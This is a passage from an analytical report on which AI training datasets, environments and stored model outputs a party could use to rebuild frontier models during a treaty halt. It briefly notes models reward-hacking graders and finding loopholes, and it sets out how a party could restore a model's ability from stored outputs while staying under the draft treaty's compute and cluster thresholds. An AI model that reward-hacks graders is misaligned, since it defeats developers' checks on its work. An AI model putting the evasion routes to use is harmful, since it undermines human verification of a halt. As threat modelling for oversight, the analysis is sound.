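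Total spending is large, though well below spending on chips. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Mercor, an American company that hires professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) takes that figure from the company's accounts and adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. In November the company raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Riley, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, 2026).

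More than 35 start-ups sell training environments, and AI companies also build their own. But *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count that gives four American firms over 75% of the market. For one test suite, Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, who spent five to ten days building simulated companies with files and working software. If all of them worked throughout, that was 1,280 to 2,560 days of expert labour, or roughly five to ten working years.

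Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the biggest bottleneck, ahead of money and experts. Someone has to manage the experts, check that they aren't pasting in a chatbot's answers, and test every grader. Even well-known public tasks can be faulty. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, and that 59.4% of 138 problems examined had serious defects.

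A state without such an industry might therefore struggle to replace lost environments. Dagher, who wants the US government to ban sales of this data to Chinese developers, argues that China's own suppliers are weak and that its six leading labs spend over $500 million a year with American ones. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the estimate covers data labelling in general and that there is no separate figure for environments. The weakness of Chinese suppliers may be temporary. The Chinese start-up UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly seeking about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors.

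### How the data ages

Preference data has an unusual weakness because it consists of judgements on a particular model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model learns to score the kinds of answer in its training data, and that its scores become less accurate as the language model changes and writes other kinds. Even an unlimited number of labels on the old answers may not fix this.

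Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained small models on either stored answers or answers the model had just written itself. Both sets used prompts from the same public dataset and labels from the same AI judge, so the main difference was the source of the answers. The researchers then measured how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers.

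| Starting model | Win rate at start | Change with stored pairs | Change with fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 points | +9.5 points |
| Zephyr-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.1% | +12.7 points | +5.6 points |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 points | −1.6 points |

Sun and colleagues argue that stored pairs worked better for Zephyr because a model with little preference training first needs varied examples of good and bad answers, and its own answers are too alike to provide them. Later it needs comparisons among answers of the quality it can already produce. The second round of training fits this explanation. After one round on stored pairs, Zephyr gained only 3.0 points from a second round on stored pairs but 12.5 from a round on fresh pairs.

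Old preference data seems to help most when applied to a raw pretrained model, which is where a party rebuilding a model would start. The party would then need new labels to get the rest of the benefit. *CroCo* (2026) found a similar limit when it trained a 9-billion-parameter model on preference pairs written by a different model. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, much smaller than the gains from training on the model's own answers.

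Old pairs are still useful. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models on answers from weaker models. The 8-billion-weight model's average test score was 63.9 before this training. It fell to 56.1 when they used the better answer in each pair as a demonstration, but rose to 64.5 when they instead used the same pairs as preference data. The model could learn from the difference between two answers even when both were worse than its own.

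Developers can also reduce the problem by keeping a reward model, an AI judge trained on stored human preferences, and using it to score new answers. Nvidia trained one for the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same preference dataset for a later model, which wrote new answers for a reward model to score. The match between the reward model and the model being trained still matters. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), results dropped significantly when the two came from different base models or had learned from different prompts. Among well-matched reward models, a higher benchmark score made little difference once the reward model was reasonably good.

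None of these experiments tested a party rebuilding its own earlier model. If that party used the old corpus and recipe, the new model's answers would probably resemble the old ones, so the stored labels would fit them better than labels borrowed from another company's model.

Demonstrations stay useful longer because they do not depend on the model's own answers. They lose their value once the model surpasses whoever wrote them, as Geng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model had. A party starting again from a raw pretrained model would begin well below that level.

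Environments work with any model that can use their tools, because the grader checks results and does not compare them with stored answers. Kourabi and Patel describe website replicas as a one-time purchase that companies reuse for later models. Tasks do eventually stop being useful to a frontier developer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once a model succeeds in about 70% of attempts, because comparing attempts teaches less when most of them succeed.

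For reconstitution, this kind of ageing is mostly reversible, because a new pretrained model would fail many of the tasks its predecessor had mastered, making them useful again. A company that had kept its old tasks as well as its newest ones would have a progression from easy to hard, which Barber and Denain's interviewees said they wanted. It would also have spent years fixing its graders against reward hacking by models about as strong as the new one. The collection would be less helpful for going beyond the old level, because a stronger model might solve most of the tasks or find new loopholes.

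### What AI judges can replace

The case against worrying about these stocks is that AI already does much of the work cheaply. Lambert puts the cost of an AI preference label at under one cent. For Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, GPT-4o labelled preference data built from 271,000 prompts for about $10,000. Human labels for that many prompts would have cost $271,000 at even one dollar each. Geng and colleagues did without a strong judge by assuming that a model with 3 billion weights writes better answers than one with 1.5 billion. A model trained on the resulting data matched Tülu 3's performance on 11 tests.

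Anyone can download models of that size, so a party that lost its preference data could quickly produce a serviceable replacement, though it may not be enough for a frontier model. Lambert writes that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but may pass on the biases of the model that produced them. Academic experiments often find the two about equally good, yet leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. If a halt also removed the strongest models, the models left to produce labels would be weaker than those used today.

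AI judges and automatic pipelines also help build training environments. Models can write grading criteria, install software and plant bugs for other models to repair. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) points to NeMo Gym, a collection of environments that Nvidia has released openly, and the company's training covered mathematics, coding, search and general tool use. A lost collection of ordinary coding tasks would therefore be fairly easy to replace. Environments for professional work would be harder to replace, because someone must know what a correct tax return or medical plan looks like and make sure that a model cannot exploit the grader.

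Environments and expert-written tasks for professional work are the post-training data that best combine being small, privately owned and slow to replace. Preference data is just as private and even smaller, but a rebuilding party could collect a new batch in weeks and would need fresh labels anyway. Demonstrations are also easier to replace, since models can already write most of them.

It is hard to say how long it would take to replace a full set of professional environments. Experts built Mercor's suite in days, and a government could run many such projects at once. But companies built up their collections over years by finding what a model could not do, ordering new tasks and repairing faulty ones. A halt would also remove most of the demand for this work. Mercor gets about 91% of its revenue from developers of general-purpose models, and without them its experts and quality-control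 staff would probably move to other jobs. An old set of working environments would become more valuable to a party that had kept one as the halt went on.

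## Synthetic data and stored model outputs

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Developers use it at every stage of training. It complicates any plan to remove only the weights or only the data, because each can be partly converted into the other. Training uses a lot of computing to turn data into weights, and running the finished model turns some of what the weights store back into data with far less computing. A developer that has deleted a model may therefore still hold much of its skill in saved outputs.

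### Rewriting web text

The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes between rewriting a web page as clear prose like Wikipedia's and rewriting it as questions and answers.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion weights from scratch on 21 billion tokens each. The models trained on rewritten text got half their tokens from web pages with a high score for educational value and half from rewritten pages of the same kind. The model trained on the best ordinary web corpus averaged 13.8 out of 100 across 12 tests. Rewriting pages as tutorials, lists of questions, tables or worked mathematical problems raised the average to between 14.3 and 15.3, and using a different rewriting model raised the figure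 for tables to 17.2. Random variation between runs was at most about 0.5. Some of the gain may come from format, since question-and-answer text resembles the tests. The models trained on rewritten text also did slightly worse on tests of common sense.

The rewriting model did not need to be strong. One with a billion weights gave a score of 15.3, while a 27-billion-weight model from the same family gave 14.8. *BeyondWeb* (2025) likewise found that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of the data. Niklaus and colleagues then produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours, which would cost about $29,000 at $2 an hour. At that speed, rewriting a corpus as large as Olmo 3's would take about 13% of the chip time used to train the larger Olmo 3 model.

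A small public model can do the rephrasing, and the information comes from the original pages, so a rephrased corpus contains little of a frontier model's ability. If the model is allowed to add its own material, the corpus can also contain some of the model's knowledge. *RePro* (2025) compares faithful rephrasing with freer generation and concludes that much of the gain from freer generation probably comes from knowledge in the generating model's weights.

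*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the French AI company PleIAs generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles containing about 80 million tokens. The company first trained two helper models on the outputs of a frontier model. One wrote varied questions about each passage, and the other wrote answers with reasoning. A model with 600 million weights trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. It led by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points on open questions, even after the other two had received extra training in how to answer.

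However, SYNTH scored only 10.0 in Niklaus and colleagues' tests, while ordinary educational web pages scored 11.8. One likely reason is that the two groups used different tests and training lengths. Another is SYNTH's narrow source material, as its makers found that their models lagged on questions that need broad knowledge of the web. Expanding a small corpus a thousandfold can teach a model to use the facts in it, but adds few new facts.

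### Problems with checked answers

A model can also attempt a problem many times while software discards the wrong answers. The software compares mathematical answers with known ones and, as in a training environment, runs code against tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public, so it had one of its older models write programs that produced test inputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company threw out tests that known correct solutions failed, then chose tests that caught solutions known to be wrong.

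A model can also write the problems. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 public reasoning problems. They then had the trained model write 100,000 problems with answers, used Google's Gemini 2.5 to remove faulty ones, and drew 57,000 from the rest. A fresh copy of the original model, trained only on these, did about as well as the first trained model on four mathematics tests. The weights had retained enough to produce a working substitute for the problem set. But Gemini is much stronger than the model that wrote the problems, and a party without such a strong checker might get a worse set.

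Checking also lets a developer train a student, the model that learns from the outputs, on better answers than its teacher usually gives. If the teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of five, the chance that it solves the problem at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%. The developer can keep only the correct attempts, so the student learns from good solutions to a problem that the teacher usually fails. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest on a single attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts.

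A student can therefore exceed its teacher, though the best available evidence shows a small gain. DeepSeek sampled answers from an intermediate version of R1, kept the correct ones, then went back to the pretrained model and trained it on them. The new version solved 33.2% of a set of hard programming problems, compared with 30.4% for the version that wrote the answers. The two did about equally well on problems of medium difficulty. The training set also included other material, so the checked answers may not account for the whole difference.

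Checking a teacher model's answers cannot supply a solution the model never finds. It also works poorly for essays or advice, which have no reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond existing ability may still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-R1's archive of reasoning

R1 writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek stored 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only correct answers. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. About three quarters of the examples were mathematics or programming. At four bytes per token, the examples take up 17 gigabytes, while R1's 671 billion weights take up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each.

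DeepSeek then used the archive to distill smaller public models, which means training them on the outputs of another model. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. For comparison, it gave a long course of reinforcement learning to an undistilled copy of one of them.

| Model | Contest mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion weights) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
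| 32-billion-weight student trained on the archive | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same starting model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 1.5-billion-weight student trained on the archive | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The larger student model reached 87–91% of R1's scores with about a twentieth of the weights. A model trained by reinforcement learning, with more than five million attempts at problems, did worse on all three tests than the one trained on 800,000 stored examples for two or three passes. The smallest student scored 28.9% in contest mathematics, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o in science. Training on traces probably transfers a method of working more easily than it transfers knowledge.

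Outputs from models released after R1 (January 2025) are useful in the same way. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.8% and 54.8% after training with the traces. The low starting score probably reflects trouble with the answer format as well as weak mathematics. On a harder set, the student scored 12.1–16.3% with the traces and 11.3% with answers alone, so a student this small absorbed little of the more difficult skill.

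Archives that lack the full reasoning are still useful. In the same experiments, students learned from summaries of the traces, though less than from the full traces. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct a plausible trace from a stored final response. Students trained on the reconstructed traces improved on all four tests, even with only 1,250 examples.

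Later processing can also improve stored traces. *TraceForge* (2026) rewrites a teacher's reasoning in a style closer to the student's. In two comparisons that held the questions and answers fixed, students trained on the rewritten traces scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than those trained on the originals. An archive stored at the start of a halt could therefore become more useful as methods improve, even without access to the model that produced it.

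### Recovering training data from weights

A party that had kept its weights but lost its datasets could try to recover the data from the weights. Barbero and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Chat models are post-trained on conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. When the researchers gave OLMo 2 only the opening markers, it generated a question and then an answer. Many of the million samples closely matched training examples in meaning, though seldom word for word.

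They then filtered the output with Gemini 2.5, as before, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 on about 930,000 samples instead of the original 939,000 examples.

| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| General knowledge | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.2% | 50.3% |

A model trained on the recovered data matched one trained on the original data on some tests, but scored a quarter lower on following precise instructions. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the recovered data contained too few examples of such instructions. A developer that noticed this gap could add more.

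Another approach is to search public text for a substitute for the original training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) start with a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They estimate how training on each public document would change the weights, then choose documents one at a time so that the sum of these changes points in the same direction as the change from fine-tuning. A model trained on 1,000 documents chosen this way sorted news stories into four topics with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random documents and 88% for the real data. With 14 categories, the method did much worse, with 60% accuracy compared with 88% for the real data.

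A model's weights also contain some information about its training data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each domain, with an average error of about 5 percentage points for one small model and 10 for another. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) used reinforcement learning to extract training text from models and found that the weights hold more information about that text than earlier methods had revealed.

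All these methods work best on small post-training datasets, because weights have too little room for a whole pretraining corpus. One estimate in *It's All Training* is that a language model can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, that comes to

32 × 10^9 weights × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 = 14.4 × 10^9 bytes = 14.4 gigabytes.

The model was pretrained on about 25 terabytes of text. Even if that text were compressed tenfold, the weights would have room for less than 1% of it. Training keeps general patterns and often-repeated facts but loses most of the exact wording, the rare details and any record of where the text came from, so anyone with only the weights could not run a new filter over the original pages.

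Turning weights into outputs loses different things. An archive covers only the questions that somebody asked, and R1's archive is thin outside mathematics and programming. The computing costs also differ enormously. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight in use, compared with six for training on one. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights on each token, so writing the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept took about

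2 × 37 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^9 = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is about a ten-thousandth of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek also generated answers that it threw away, but it put the total for creating the whole archive at only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

### Model collapse

Models degrade when each generation learns from the output of earlier ones, an effect called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), using a language model of 125 million weights. They fine-tuned the model on a standard set of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each. This produced an artificial dataset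 as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation.

When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points over the generations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth generation produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. The degradation was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

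Model collapse happens mainly because a finite sample can miss rare things. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues describe a population in which 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people contains no red hats 82% of the time. A model trained on such a sample will never produce red hats, and neither will any later model that learns only from its output. Imperfect training adds further errors, which can also build up from one model to the next. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples, its spread eventually shrinks to zero.

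The main reply is that developers have no reason to throw away real data at each step. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. Keeping earlier synthetic data also helps. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reported worse results from training only on the latest batch. Filtering is another safeguard. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model writes new questions, a selection step keeps a small share of them, and a strong labeller supplies verified answers. Each new model then starts from the same pretrained weights, so errors in one model's weights do not pass directly to the next.

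Niklaus and colleagues' larger experiments also found that all four of their synthetic formats did better mixed with original web text than alone, by as much as two points for tutorials. Mixes with any synthetic share from 10% to 90% beat ordinary web text, and those with 60–80% did best.

Some theorists are less optimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that each generation may need fresh real data. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data, so a model could meet that definition and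 still be very useful.

Model collapse does little to protect a halt, because a party that rebuilt a model from stored outputs would go through one generation of copying, perhaps two, and could mix in as much public human-written text as it liked. AI-written text on the open web is a separate problem for anyone who has to collect a new corpus.

### Deleted weights and surviving outputs

If a halt required DeepSeek to destroy every copy of R1's weights but not its outputs, the company would still have a 17-gigabyte archive of those outputs, small enough to fit on a memory stick. By training a public 32-billion-weight model on the archive, it could recover most of R1's ability in mathematics and programming. Two or three passes through the archive would take 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty would require advance notice. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster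 that the treaty would leave unregistered, could complete the training in three to five days at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A single pass through an archive twelve times as large would also stay under the threshold.

The archive would also help rebuild R1, because DeepSeek trained R1 on the same examples. If the company still had the pretrained model that R1 was built on, it could skip R1-Zero, the experimental model whose outputs started the process. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours used in R1's post-training. If the pretrained model was gone too, DeepSeek would first have to repeat the pretraining run, which took far more chip-hours and which the archive would not shorten.

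It is uncertain how well this would work for the strongest models of 2026. Much of their value comes from doing long tasks with software tools, and none of these experiments tested whether training on stored records of such work passes on the skill equally well. A student model also needs enough capacity to learn from the outputs, so a party limited to small public models would recover less. But a frontier developer probably holds far more than 800,000 outputs, including logs of its models' attempts in training environments, and its graders have already marked which attempts succeeded. An order to destroy the weights but not those logs would leave the developer with data that could restore part of the models' capability.

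## Which datasets could be replaced if they were lost

A stored dataset speeds up a rebuild only if its owner could not quickly get something as good. Almost every pretraining corpus includes Wikipedia, for example, but keeping a copy saves almost no time, because anyone can download another within hours.

A party that has lost a dataset can make it again, or it can train on a public substitute and use more computing to make up the difference. Say that remaking the data takes r months and that the party needs w months anyway to get its chips ready. A training run on the lost data would take t months, and the lost data has a compute multiplier of m over the substitute. Remaking the data delays the party by r − w months, or not at all if r is smaller than w. Using the substitute delays it by (m − 1)t months. The party will take the faster route, so a retained copy saves

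min(max(0, r − w), (m − 1)t) months.

If a corpus takes six months to remake and the chips take four months to prepare, remaking the corpus delays the rebuild by two months. If the training run takes two months and the multiplier is 1.5, using the substitute adds only one month, so the retained copy saves only one month. The formula fails for skills that the substitute does not teach at all. Extra training on web pages will not replace an environment for practising tax returns, so for data of that kind only the time to remake it matters.

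OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a rough inventory of what a frontier developer holds. It lists Common Crawl and other public datasets, the company's own crawl, partners' archives, private datasets from third parties, user conversations, synthetic data and work by hired professionals. The text comes to more than 10 trillion tokens, which is the top band on the form, so the true figure could be much higher. The summary does not break the total down by source.

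### The public baseline

The public baseline is the data that anyone can already download, and no agreement could recall it. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, which has kept adding snapshots of two to three billion pages each since the ones used for Olmo 3.

Other groups have already done much of the processing. In 2024, a group of universities and companies released DCLM-Pool, which contains about 240 trillion tokens of text extracted from Common Crawl with hardly any filtering. FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, is a filtered corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute has also released the finished Olmo 3 corpus.

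A data centre with a connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy a 60-terabyte corpus in 80 minutes and a 25-petabyte raw crawl in 23 days, if the servers at the other end can keep up. It is hard to say how many copies exist, but OpenAI, Reflection and the Allen Institute have all independently trained on Common Crawl, and taking the original offline would not remove their copies.

The public baseline has gaps. Common Crawl visits only some of the pages on each site, mostly saves the HTML without the images and scripts, and skips sites that ask not to be crawled. A company with its own crawler can fill some of these gaps, and better filters like Reflection's are a further advantage.

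### Blocked crawlers and AI-written pages

Collecting the web again is becoming harder. Many sites now turn away crawlers that gather training data, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a site disallows. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supply widely used corpora. It tracked each site's robots.txt and terms of service over time and weighted the sites by how much text they contribute to C4, a corpus Google made from a 2019 crawl. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt rules closed off about 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of those from the most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of the corpus.

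A robots.txt file is only a request. OpenAI says its crawler follows these files and does not try to get past paywalls, but a government rebuilding a model in secret could ignore them. But network companies can block crawlers that a site does not want. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. A crawler can pose as an ordinary visitor, though fetching billions of pages that way without being noticed would probably be slow.

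These restrictions apply to new crawls but don't affect old snapshots. A party that lost its files could still download much of what the sites published before they restricted crawling. It could not recover later text, or earlier pages that Common Crawl never visited. OpenAI dates its own crawl from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so the oldest material presumably came from someone else's crawl, unless the dates refer to when the pages were published.

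New pages are also a less reliable source of human writing. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran AI-detection software on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl published between January 2020 and May 2025. It counted an article as AI-written if the software flagged more than half of it. On that definition, AI wrote about half of new articles by November 2024, and the share then levelled off. The software wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release.

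Ahrefs, which sells search tools, used a looser definition and found some AI text in 74% of 900,000 new pages from April 2025, though only 2.5% of the pages seemed to be entirely AI-written. Detectors can miss AI text that a person has edited. Graphite's sample also leaves out newspapers and other sites that block Common Crawl, and people probably write more of the text on those sites. Both samples end in spring 2025, and the share of AI text may well have risen since.

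As AI writing spreads across the web, a party that collected a new corpus from recent pages would have more filtering to do, and would run some risk of model collapse if it used nothing else. But rebuilding a model from 2026 does not require pages written after that year, and anyone can download Common Crawl's snapshots from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which contain very little AI text. Old crawls are therefore becoming more valuable, but a party that has kept a private one gains little advantage from it.

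### OpenAI's cached web

OpenAI also indexes and caches web pages so that its models can practise searching and browsing on them, a use separate from pretraining. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes building an "offline world" for training and testing its models. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the company switched the models to a stored version of the web for safety and security. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, reports that the arrangement covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning.

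OpenAI also has an archive of this kind for its customers. ChatGPT has an offline search option that draws on OpenAI's "indexed and cached web content" instead of the live web, according to a help page quoted by Search Engine Roundtable.

Tasks built on stored web pages keep the same answers, so a model can attempt each one thousands of times under identical conditions during training. On the live web, the answer to a task such as finding the cheapest hotel in a town changes from day to day, so the grader goes out of date.

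A party that lost such an archive could make a rough substitute from Common Crawl. It would have to build a search index and find the images and scripts that many pages need to work. It would also need new tasks, because the old ones depend on what particular pages contained on a particular day. This would probably take a capable team some months, and longer if the sites have since closed to crawlers.

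### Conversations, licensed archives and model outputs

Usually, only the company that runs a product has its users' conversations. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, depending on users' settings. These conversations show what people want from a model and how they respond when it fails, which paid labellers can only imitate. WildChat, a public collection, has about a million conversations with ChatGPT from users who agreed to share them.

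Lost chatbot conversations would be easier to replace if the halt let chatbots keep running. The draft treaty would let people go on using existing models, so a company with a popular chatbot would soon collect new conversations. If a halt closed the chatbots, the company could not collect new ones, and the old logs would be the only large record of what users had asked for. A state that had never had a popular chatbot could not build such a record quickly in either case.

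Licensed archives are easier to replace, because the owner normally keeps the original. OpenAI's partnerships can include access to non-public archives and metadata, and the company also gets private datasets from other third parties it does not name. A developer that lost its copy could ask for another. A government could compel publishers in its own country to hand over their archives, but would need publishers abroad to cooperate. The main danger is that a supplier goes out of business during a long halt and nobody preserves its files.

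Synthetic data can be the easiest kind to replace or the hardest, depending on whether the models that generated it still exist. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and it can produce more such text as long as it has those models. A thousand chips could remake an archive like DeepSeek-R1's in an afternoon. If a halt destroyed the weights of the models that generated the text, the stored copies could be replaced only with weaker text from public models.

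### Scanned books

Printed books contain a lot of text that has never been online, and those from before 2022 are free of chatbot writing. AI companies have therefore been buying them in bulk. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) draws on court documents and press reports to describe Anthropic's programme, which is the best documented. Contractors cut off the spines, ran the loose pages through fast scanners and sent the paper for recycling. The contractors' proposals mentioned 500,000 to two million books over six months.

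Amazon has a similar operation. Maiberg (2026) reported in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* that a bookseller with an order for about 1,000 books hid a tracking device in one of them. The book went through a warehouse in Wisconsin to an Amazon site in Las Vegas, where employees say they cut up and scan books. Amazon told Maiberg that it buys books to improve its products and services, but did not mention AI training.

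The evidence about other buyers is weaker. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report of bulk orders in several countries. One seller in New York State went from about three online orders a day to dozens. Many of the buyers do not identify themselves, and the booksellers only suspect that they are AI companies.

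Some of the books in these purchases would be easy to find again. An organisation called 2077AI asked a Dutch antiquarian dealer for 3,001 titles, to be shipped to China. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, from publishers such as Elsevier and Oxford University Press (Sataua, 2026, *This bookseller thought a large request was 'spam'*). University libraries hold many such books. Anthropic told Sataua that it neither acquires nor destroys rare or antiquarian books, and SmarterArticles found almost no verifiable source for the popular story that scanning has destroyed the last copies of eighteenth-century texts.

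Most of a lost collection of scans could be replaced, but slowly. Scanning two million books again would take six months at the contractors' highest rate. It would cost about $60 million plus the price of the books, assuming 300 pages a book and roughly 10 cents a page, the low end of SmarterArticles' price range. The books may not be very hard to find. Sataua describes a company, ISBNdb, that advertised orders of up to a million printed books for AI developers, though it has since taken the web pages down.

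Pirate libraries are a much faster source of books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from two of them, and later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit. A state preparing to break a treaty would probably ignore copyright. A private scan would then matter only for books that the pirate libraries lack.

Books are also a small part of a corpus by volume. Two million books of 100,000 tokens each would total 200 billion tokens, or 2% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. They may be more useful than their volume suggests, since developers can train on good text several times, but losing them probably wouldn't delay a rebuild by very long.

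Waiting would make some titles harder to find. US judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought was fair use, partly because each digital copy replaced a printed one. SmarterArticles argues that this reasoning rewards companies for destroying the printed copies. When only three or four copies of a book survive, each purchase leaves noticeably fewer for the next buyer, though it makes no difference for a book with thousands.

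### Rebuilding the pipeline

A data pipeline is easier to replace than the rarer kinds of source material. A party that lost its pipeline could start from the published Olmo 3 pipeline, which is cheap to run, but it would still lack its own private classifiers and records of failed experiments.

AI agents might be able to redo much of that work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noted in connection with the crossed experiment of 2026 that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones an automated researcher could find by testing. An agent can write a new filter, apply it to a sample of web pages, train a small model on the result and compare its scores with those of a model trained on the unfiltered sample. It keeps the filter if the scores improve, then tries another. The work needs little physical equipment beyond chips, and the agent can use the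 scores from each trial to judge whether the change helped.

The trials also take little compute. Training one small model of the size the Allen Institute used to choose its mixture takes about 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, could train about a thousand of these a day at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Training such small models uses chips inefficiently, so a few hundred a day is more realistic, but that is still enough to repeat the institute's mixing experiment in a day.

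Models have already made related improvements. OpenAI describes an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark that rewards developers for cutting the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The model devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, which improved the result significantly. The schedule is part of the training method, not the data, but an agent would develop a data filter through the same cycle of changes and small training runs. Because the schedule is only one setting in one small benchmark, the result is only weak evidence that agents could rebuild a frontier company's whole pipeline.

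Small trials can also mislead, because small models tend to do best with stricter filtering than large ones need. An agent that relied on Reflection's smallest test models would have discarded two thirds of the English web text that the company kept for Beam. Correcting such errors takes larger runs, which a halt would forbid or at least expose to inspectors. The agents would also be weaker if the halt had removed the best models.

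Even so, pipelines are probably the only stock that becomes easier to replace over time, as long as people keep publishing methods and capable models remain available. Agents cannot make the source material easier to replace, because filtering cannot recover pages that nobody saved.

The table compares the stocks. The times are rough estimates for a government that has money, servers and skilled staff and ignores copyright.

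| Stock | Public substitute | Time to remake | Does waiting make it harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web crawl | Common Crawl | About a month to copy | No, for old snapshots |
| Curated web corpus | FineWeb, Olmo 3 corpus | Hours to download, months to match a private one | No |
| Private copies of pages now closed to crawlers | Older Common Crawl snapshots, in part | Often impossible | Yes |
| Pipeline code, classifiers and notes | Published recipes | Weeks to months | No, probably easier |
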